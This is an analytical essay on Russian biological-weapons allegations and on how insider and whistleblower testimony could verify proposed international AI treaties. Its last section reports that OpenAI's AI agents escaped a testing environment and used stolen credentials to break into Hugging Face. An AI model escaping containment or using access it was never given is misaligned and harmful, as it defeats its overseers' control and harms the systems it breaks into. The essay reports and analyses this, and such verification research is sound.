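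An outside biologist who examined the papers thought most of them described ordinary production and safety testing. But he was puzzled that a secret military laboratory would make substances that dozens of civilian institutes could already make, and that some of the animal tests made no sense for a medicine. These are good grounds for suspicion, and more specific than anything in the public American reports. But Dossier published no order to make a weapon, and Leitenberg told it there was no precise information on whether weapons tests continued.

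Outsiders also cannot test the unnamed scientist the way the British tested Pasechnik. His most useful remark was that a small group could do forbidden work with standard equipment and give no outward sign of it. If he is right, analysts using satellite photographs could miss a real program as easily as they could suspect an innocent laboratory.

Spending figures may also be misleading. Robert Petersen of the Danish Centre for Biosecurity and Biopreparedness told Dossier that nobody knows how much of the announced modernization took place or how much of the budget was lost to corruption.

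### The island laboratory

In August 2026 Ukraine's military intelligence service (HUR) drew attention to a laboratory on Lisiy Island, in a reservoir in Russia's Tver region. HUR says Vladimir Putin ordered the creation of the "Center for Experimental Physiology" there to help ensure Russia's defense and security. Euromaidan Press reports that the surrounding waters have been closed to fishing, swimming and boating since 2023. NV's *HUR* reports that the agency's spokesman, Andrii Cherniak, said only that the center "may" be conducting research related to biological weapons.

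RFE/RL published its own investigation, *A Secluded Russian Island May Hold Bioweapons Secrets*, on September 3. It reported that the center is affiliated with an institute accused of developing biological weapons for the Russian military. *У Росії на секретному острові створили центр для роботи з небезпечними вірусами* (Бордовський, 2026), a Ukrainian summary of the findings, dates the construction to between 2021 and 2025. It identifies the director as Vladimir Maksimov, who came from the 48th Institute and used to run a military virology center.

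The link to the military is fairly well supported, because journalists found it as well as Ukrainian military intelligence (HUR). The charge of weapons work comes from HUR, which is fighting a war against Russia and gains from damaging its reputation. The island location is weak evidence for that charge, because an island suits dangerous research of any kind. The United States put its own animal disease center on one, Plum Island. Maksimov's career is also weak evidence, since few people are qualified to run a high-security virus laboratory, and many of those in Russia will have worked for the army.

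### A death at an anti-plague institute

On October 2, 2026, Russian media reported that a 28-year-old woman who worked at the anti-plague institute near Irkutsk, in Siberia, had died of pneumonic plague, the form that attacks the lungs. Health authorities were monitoring nearly 200 people, according to The Moscow Times' *Nearly 200 People Under Observation After Irkutsk Lab Worker Dies From Plague* (2026). Russian media said that a test tube had broken while she was working in late September, according to *Trump Rusiji ponudil pomoč ob morebitnem izbruhu pljučne kuge* (2026), an agency report in the Slovenian newspaper Primorske novice.

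Russian officials confirmed that the woman had died, but not that she had plague or that there had been a laboratory accident. Akiva's *What To Know About Russia’s Anti-Plague Institute Suspected Of Plague Leak* reports that the regional governor, Igor Kobzev, said she had died of pneumonia of unknown origin. He also said that doctors had found no microorganisms in her body connected with her work, and that none of her colleagues had fallen ill. The authorities still quarantined the hospital that had treated her, but this was a reasonable precaution against an unidentified lung infection and doesn't show that they knew it was plague.

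President Donald Trump offered American help, and the Kremlin welcomed the offer. Its spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, told reporters to rely on the Russian public health agency, not rumors. The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump, Vladimir Putin to discuss suspected plague case* quotes US Secretary of State Marco Rubio as saying, "Maybe there's nothing there, maybe it's bigger than we thought, we don't know."

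By October 7 the United States had delivered a démarche urging Russia to be more open and formally requested more information, according to ABC News' *US issues formal complaint to Russia over response to suspected death* (2026). After the Sverdlovsk outbreak, Washington took eleven months to ask Moscow for an explanation.

The early reports left the cause of death unsettled. Russia could resolve much of the doubt by letting a foreign laboratory test samples from the patient. But even a confirmed case of plague would reveal little about whether the institute works on weapons. The Irkutsk institute is a civilian body that has openly studied plague since 1934, and the bacterium lives in wild animals in parts of Siberia. A worker could catch it during lawful research. In Sverdlovsk, by contrast, the anthrax came from a closed military compound. The anti-plague institutes contributed to the Soviet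 weapons program, which explains why the death alarmed people abroad, but their past role is not evidence of what this institute does now.

### Russia's denials and counter-charges

Russian denials have also changed over time. Yeltsin admitted the Soviet program in 1992, but Dossier reports that by 1995 Russian diplomats were insisting that neither the Soviet Union nor Russia had ever had biological weapons. This contradicted the statement Russia had signed with the United States and Britain three years earlier. Later officials have mostly attacked the American evidence. In 2021 the Foreign Ministry's spokeswoman, Maria Zakharova, dismissed that year's compliance report as "information noise", according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Lodges Arms Control, Nonproliferation Concerns*. She fairly complained that there was no conclusive public proof, but Russia could have answered the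 charge by opening the three institutes.

Moscow has made accusations of its own. *Russian disinformation related to biological weapons, 1998-2021* (2021) records an early example from 2003, when a Russian scientist named Kolesnikov called the SARS virus a weapon designed to target a particular race. In 2015 Nikolai Patrushev, the secretary of Russia's Security Council, said the number of laboratories under American control had grown twentyfold and that several were in former Soviet republics. Leitenberg told Dossier that these were old Soviet facilities that Western countries had undertaken to convert into civilian disease research centers.

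Russia used a similar claim about American-funded laboratories in Ukraine to help justify its invasion in 2022. That September it called a formal consultative meeting of the treaty's members, which reached no consensus. In October it became the first country to bring a complaint to the UN Security Council under Article VI. It proposed that the Council's fifteen members form a commission to investigate the United States and Ukraine.

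The Council voted on November 2. Russia and China supported the proposed investigation; the United States, Britain and France opposed it; and the other ten members abstained. The proposal failed because a resolution requires nine votes in favor. Had it received nine, any of the three opponents could still have vetoed it.

The vote showed that Russia had persuaded almost nobody, but it couldn't show what the laboratories were doing, because no commission ever examined them. The UN said in 2022 that it knew of no biological weapons program in Ukraine, but that is also limited evidence, because the treaty gives the UN no inspectors to look for one. The main reason to doubt the Russian charge is that Russia never produced good evidence of weapons work, even though it chose when and where to present its case.

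Russian officials have since cited documents that the US Director of National Intelligence released in June 2026. American funding for Ukrainian laboratories was already public knowledge, so further proof of it would not strengthen the charge. A document would strengthen it only by showing work on weapons, or quantities of germs too large for any peaceful use. The United States has published no such document about Sergiyev Posad either, though it says it has secret intelligence on the military institutes.

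Leitenberg fears that false accusations weaken the ban, because they give the treaty's members the impression that some country is making these weapons and getting away with it. They also make a true accusation easier to dismiss, as the yellow rain affair did in the 1980s.

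## Insider testimony in proposals for international agreements on AI

Some researchers want governments to agree on limits for the most advanced AI systems, and they expect employees to help detect cheating. Inspectors can count the machines in an AI laboratory without learning what the staff use them for, a problem that also arose with Biopreparat.

Four proposals discuss insiders at some length. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) surveys the ways one country could check on another. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six layers of verification, each of which might expose a violation the others missed. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) drafts a treaty under which the United States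 and China would lead a coalition to stop anyone from building superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people at every mental task. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) examines how governments could verify compliance with that treaty's ban on certain kinds of research.

All four recommend whistleblower programs, but their recommendations are not independent. Aaron Scher, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, wrote or co-wrote three of them, and the 2024 survey cites Baker's then-unpublished work in its entry on whistleblowers.

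### Similarities to weapons biology

AI chips, like fermenters, are dual-use. The same chips can train a forbidden model, run a permitted one for customers or simulate the weather. Scher and Thiergart think inspectors would struggle to tell these jobs apart by measuring electricity use if a government was trying to fool them. Inspectors would learn more from the code, but companies guard their code and models as closely as Pfizer guarded its drug research. Models are also easy to copy, so a company could lose its main asset if one leaked during an inspection.

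Armed forces and intelligence agencies would have even more to protect. Scher and colleagues would allow less intrusive monitoring of sensitive government computing centers but still require proof that nobody there was doing dangerous AI work. They admit that unequal rules might look unfair. A more serious danger is that a government could move forbidden work into these centers, which might become as hard to inspect as Russia's military institutes.

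Some violations of the draft treaty would be easier to prove than violations of the BWC, which depend on purpose. The draft would ban any training run that used more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and would require approval and monitoring above 10²². A witness who could prove that a run exceeded the limit would prove a violation, whatever the run was for. The draft's research ban is more like the BWC, because it covers work that would bring superintelligence materially closer, and experts can disagree in good faith about which work does that.

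### Visible computing centers and hidden research

Large computing centers are hard to hide. Scher and colleagues think that a center with the equivalent of more than 100,000 H100s, a type of Nvidia chip, would be detectable from its size and power use, and that intelligence services could probably find one with about 10,000. They are unsure whether the services could find one with 1,000, and expect detection to be difficult below 100. Yet their proposed treaty would cover every cluster larger than the equivalent of 16 H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, so governments would need sales records, domestic police work and informants to enforce it.

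Research needs much less equipment. Scher cites a study which found that about half of the new methods behind Meta's Llama 3 and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 had been developed with fewer than eight H100-equivalents, and he knows of no technique that could reliably find every cluster that small. Biopreparat's work, by contrast, required test chambers and high-security laboratories. But many ideas that work in small AI experiments fail in large ones, so a secret team would eventually need more chips and become easier to detect.

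An AI project also needs fewer people than the Soviet program, which employed 60,000 by Alibek's lower estimate. Baker and colleagues counted the contributors that companies named and found 287 for GPT-4, 529 for Llama 3 and 1,254 for Gemini. These lists probably leave out many potential witnesses, such as the workers who build and maintain data centers. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading companies have about 5,000 technical staff and note a common belief that only a few hundred people are critical to the most advanced work.

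Automation could reduce the number of witnesses further. Scher argues that once AI systems can do most AI research, a secret project will need chips but not human experts. Baker and colleagues reply that some people would probably remain as managers, builders and overseers. They also suggest that governments could require companies to train AI systems that do research to refuse to help with violations and to report them. A cheating company would have to remove or omit that training, and the people who did so could become witnesses.

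### How the proposals would use insiders

Baker and colleagues describe three layers of verification that depend on people. Whistleblower programs would let employees report violations safely. Inspectors interviewing employees might notice contradictions that the employees had not meant to reveal. National intelligence agencies would recruit sources, intercept messages and break into computers, none of which requires the other side's cooperation.

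The proposal describes its whistleblower program in the most detail. Encrypted messages are of little use to an employee whose office has cameras or whose computer the state has tampered with. Companies would therefore regularly send relevant staff to a nearby building controlled by the inspectors. Every visit would last the same amount of time, so that a long absence would not identify an informant. On a supervised computer, employees could read their employer's declarations about their own work. They could then tell the inspectors if something was wrong, without showing them the text. The two sides would agree beforehand on what the inspectors could ask.

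Scher and Thiergart rate both whistleblower programs and interviews as highly feasible in less than a year. They would add asylum guarantees, reporting channels that could withstand intense state surveillance, and neutral places for interviews. Governments could plausibly start that soon, since neither method needs new technology, but this does not show that either would catch a determined state. Scher and Thiergart think both probably would, while Baker and colleagues call their effectiveness unclear because it depends on how many accomplices there are, how loyal they are and how well they lie. The long silence of Soviet insiders supports this more cautious view.

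The draft treaty contains the broadest protections. They would apply to anyone who gave credible information about a violation in good faith, including suppliers and public officials, and to relatives and close associates at risk. Member governments would have to prevent dismissals, threats and prosecutions, and to offer asylum and travel documents. Confidentiality agreements could not lawfully stop a protected report. The draft sets no rewards, and Scher and colleagues warn that governments might see rewards as paying citizens to betray their countries.

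Scher is more willing to pay whistleblowers. He lists 28 ways to verify a research ban, with whistleblowers first among those for finding covert projects. As a model, he cites the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which gives informants 10 to 30 percent of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. That model would need changes for a secret military laboratory, because the laboratory would be unlikely to pay a fine that could fund the reward.

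The proposals also differ on lie detectors. Scher suggests sponsoring research to improve them, though he notes that scientists have not established that polygraphs are reliable for screening. Baker and colleagues agree that a better lie detector could make interviews more useful but don't recommend developing one because governments could abuse it.

### The proposals and the Soviet record

Biopreparat operated for about fifteen years before a senior insider described it to a foreign government, so inspectors should take little comfort from receiving no insider reports from a country.

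Compartmentalization also limited what each Soviet witness could report, since few employees officially knew that the work was offensive. Baker's plan to let employees check declarations would help, because people can notice a false statement about their own laboratory even if they don't know of any violation. A technician at Obolensk could have told inspectors if a declaration had left out the plague laboratories. But a technician who believed the cover story about defensive research might have confirmed a declaration that was accurate about the equipment and false about its purpose.

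The smallpox admission at Koltsovo in 1991, which senior officials then contradicted, is a good reason to question ordinary employees in private. The draft treaty would instead allow a researcher's home government to oversee the interview to prevent misconduct, and Scher repeats the suggestion. An official in the room could protect the researcher from improper foreign pressure but could also frighten them into silence. Baker's private meetings seem safer for a witness whose own government is breaking the rules.

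The draft treaty would also let governments keep testimony secret, as Britain and the United States did with Pasechnik's for three years. Scher and colleagues would rely mainly on intelligence that member governments choose to share. A government that needed a rival's help with something else could again say nothing about a defector.

An insider who went to the treaty's own technical body would face the opposite problem, because the draft requires that body to give everything it receives to the United States and China. If a Chinese or American researcher reported a violation at home, the accused government would get the report. The body must protect informants' identities, but the details of a report might identify its author even without a name. Officials could also begin cleaning up the site, as Biopreparat's managers did after Pasechnik left. The drafters could reduce this danger by exempting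 whistleblowers' reports from the sharing rule.

Even a credible report might not lead to an inspection. The draft would require a country to admit inspectors within 24 hours of a decision by the treaty's Executive Council, up to 20 times a year. But the council would decide by consensus, and its first members would be the United States and China. On a plain reading, either country could block an inspection of its own sites, as the Soviet Union could veto a UN investigation. The inspected country would also have to approve the inspectors.

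The drafters modeled this procedure on one in the Chemical Weapons Convention, which, as Scher points out, gives the inspected country no right of refusal. No member has ever used the convention's procedure, so nobody knows whether a powerful state would comply. Negotiators would also have to define what counts as a site and settle any demands for reciprocity, which helped stall the trilateral process.

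### How long a secret project might wait for a witness

The Soviet record allows a rough estimate of how soon an insider might come forward. One senior figure, Pasechnik, left in the 15 years from 1974 to 1989. Nobody has counted the people who understood the whole program, but if there were 300, his was one departure in 4,500 person-years. The chance that a given person would leave in a given year was then about 1 in 4,500.

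average wait in years = 1 ÷ (number of people × yearly chance per person)

A secret AI project with 100 such people would therefore produce its first witness after an average of 45 years. The chance of a witness within five years would be about 11 percent.

An estimate from a single departure is very uncertain. By the usual statistical standard, one event in 4,500 person-years is compatible with an average wait of about 8 years to more than 1,000. The calculation also assumes that people decide independently and are equally likely to leave, but one scandal might persuade several people to leave at once, and a careful government would pick the staff it trusted most.

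Defections became much more common after the Soviet Union collapsed. At least three insiders defected in 1992 and 1993: Alibek, Sergei Popov and a person whom Leitenberg does not name. If they also came from a group of 300, each person's yearly chance of defecting had risen to about 1 in 200. At that rate, the first defection from a project of 100 people would take two years on average.

| People in the project | Average wait at 1 in 4,500 | Chance of a witness within five years | Average wait at 1 in 200 | Chance of a witness within five years |
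|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 150 years | 3% | 7 years | 53% |
| 100 | 45 years | 11% | 2 years | 92% |
| 500 | 9 years | 43% | 5 months | Over 99% |

Even two years could be too long for an agreement on AI. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months.

### Asylum, safe channels and borders

Travel restrictions probably explain much of the difference between the two Soviet rates. In a country with open borders, Pasechnik would not have had to wait for his first trip abroad. With a safe reporting channel at home, he might not have needed to leave. Guaranteed asylum for relatives would also have helped, since he had to leave his family behind.

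Scher and colleagues expect some members of a secret project to fear superintelligence, which would give them a reason to report the project. That is plausible, but Pasechnik's long delay shows that a worried scientist may keep working. A government could also tell its AI researchers that rivals were cheating, as the KGB told Soviet scientists.

Scher suggests that national leaders publicly tell officials and researchers to report secret projects, even those their superiors ordered. He cites the CIA director's 1973 instruction that all employees report activities outside the agency's legal charter. Such a statement could help against a ministry or company that was deceiving its own government, but not if the leader had approved the project.

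A closed state could defeat most of these protections. Asylum helps only people who can reach another country, and a government can withhold passports or keep a researcher's family at home. The treaty would forbid such reprisals, but a government already breaking the treaty would have little reason to obey that part. Regular visits to the inspectors' building would help employees of declared companies, but the staff of a secret laboratory would not be on the visitors' list. Baker and colleagues concede that enough loyalty and compartmentalization might defeat their whistleblower program.

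The high rate in 1992 and 1993 also followed the collapse of the Soviet Union, and no treaty can guarantee similar conditions. Whistleblower protections would probably have more effect in open countries, so an open country might produce more reports than a closed one even if it committed fewer violations.

### False reports and ways to check them

Asylum and rewards would also attract liars, as the case of the asylum seeker Curveball suggests. A rival government or company might invent a violation to get inspectors into a competitor's laboratory. Baker and colleagues would pay informants only after someone had independently confirmed their allegations. This would discourage fabrication, but an honest witness could go unpaid if the violator had destroyed the evidence, as the Soviet military destroyed its stockpile.

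Under the draft treaty, a false report could lead to cyber sabotage or even a military attack, because a member could respond in these ways to "credible evidence" of a project to build superintelligence. Scher and colleagues call these measures a last resort and would normally require milder steps first, such as sanctions, but they make an exception for emergencies. Governments would therefore need a way to check testimony quickly.

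Inspectors can track AI chips by serial number, but they cannot keep accounts of bacteria, because bacteria multiply. The draft would require each member to register its large chip clusters, update the list at least every 90 days and announce transfers two weeks ahead. If a witness said that a company had used 2,000 registered chips for a secret training run in March, inspectors could compare the chips' power use that month with the jobs the company declared, rerun parts of those jobs on computers that both sides trust, and check for unexplained chip time.

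A gap between the operations a company declared and those its chips performed would support the witness without proving the charge. Chips often repeat calculations to save memory, so, in an example from Scher and Thiergart, a company might declare a run of 10²⁵ operations that had taken 1.5 × 10²⁵. Inspectors would have to rule out such explanations before attributing the undeclared operations to a secret project.

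Checking a claim about unregistered chips would be harder. Sales records and data center equipment suppliers might reveal a large cluster, but a few chips in an office would leave little trace. Scher notes that researchers usually write down their ideas and experiments, so a search might turn up notes or code. But a company could delete files even faster than Biopreparat disinfected Obolensk, so finding none would not show that the witness had lied.

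Specialists should also do the questioning, as they did with Pasechnik. An experienced AI engineer could ask how the team had divided the work among its chips, what had gone wrong and who had approved the run. Someone inventing a story would struggle to answer such questions consistently for days. The interviewers would need to establish how the witness knew each fact, since an employee who had only read the company's logs would add little to them.

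### The OpenAI dismissals of October 2026

A dispute at OpenAI shows how a company's secrecy rules can conflict with disclosure to outsiders, even outsiders the company invited. In July 2026, a large group of OpenAI's AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, escaped from a testing environment and used stolen credentials to break into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) reports that OpenAI brought in METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, to investigate. METR published its findings in late August.

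On October 1 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety team. Tomek Korbak had been METR's technical contact at the company, Mikita Balesni had also worked on OpenAI's own investigation of the break-in, and Jasmine Wang was a program manager.

OpenAI said a thorough investigation had found that the three researchers it fired "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). It also said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out." *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company described a pattern of misconduct but did not give specific reasons or link the dismissals to METR.

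The three researchers gave different accounts of what had happened to them. Korbak said OpenAI had told him verbally that the problem was how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Wang said the company had accused her of accessing an executive's email. She said OpenAI had given her that access for recruiting, and that the IT department had not removed it when she told them she no longer needed it. Balesni believed that all three had lost their jobs for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests. He had been working with other companies on commitments to keep advanced AI systems open to monitoring, and the researchers' joint letter said he had removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them.

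In the letter, published on October 8, they also denied leaking concerns about the monitoring of OpenAI's Astra model to the news site The Information. They feared OpenAI might use the dismissals to justify ending its work with METR or giving outside auditors much less access.

The public evidence does not show who is right. OpenAI may have good reasons to keep personnel matters private, but without details, outsiders cannot judge whether its rules were clear or whether the three researchers broke them. The researchers have an obvious interest in defending their conduct. Only Korbak's account directly concerns what an employee may tell an outside evaluator, and both sides could be partly right about it. OpenAI could have assigned him to work with METR and still had a valid objection to something he sent.

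Baker's proposal addresses this problem better than the draft treaty does. If a company and an evaluator agree in writing on what employees may disclose, both can tell an authorized answer from a breach. The treaty protects people who report violations or extinction risks to the coalition or a member government, so it might not have covered Korbak, who was working with METR, a private organization, as part of his job.

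If a similar case fell under the treaty, the Executive Council would have to decide whether the dismissal was retaliation. The employer would probably deny it, as OpenAI has, and the council would need access to internal messages and personnel records to check. The draft's whistleblower rules do not mention such records.

The three researchers wrote that their dismissals had made colleagues afraid to speak. If they are right, the dismissals have made future disclosures less likely whether or not OpenAI had sound reasons for them, because employees who don't know those reasons cannot tell whether they would be dismissed for speaking.
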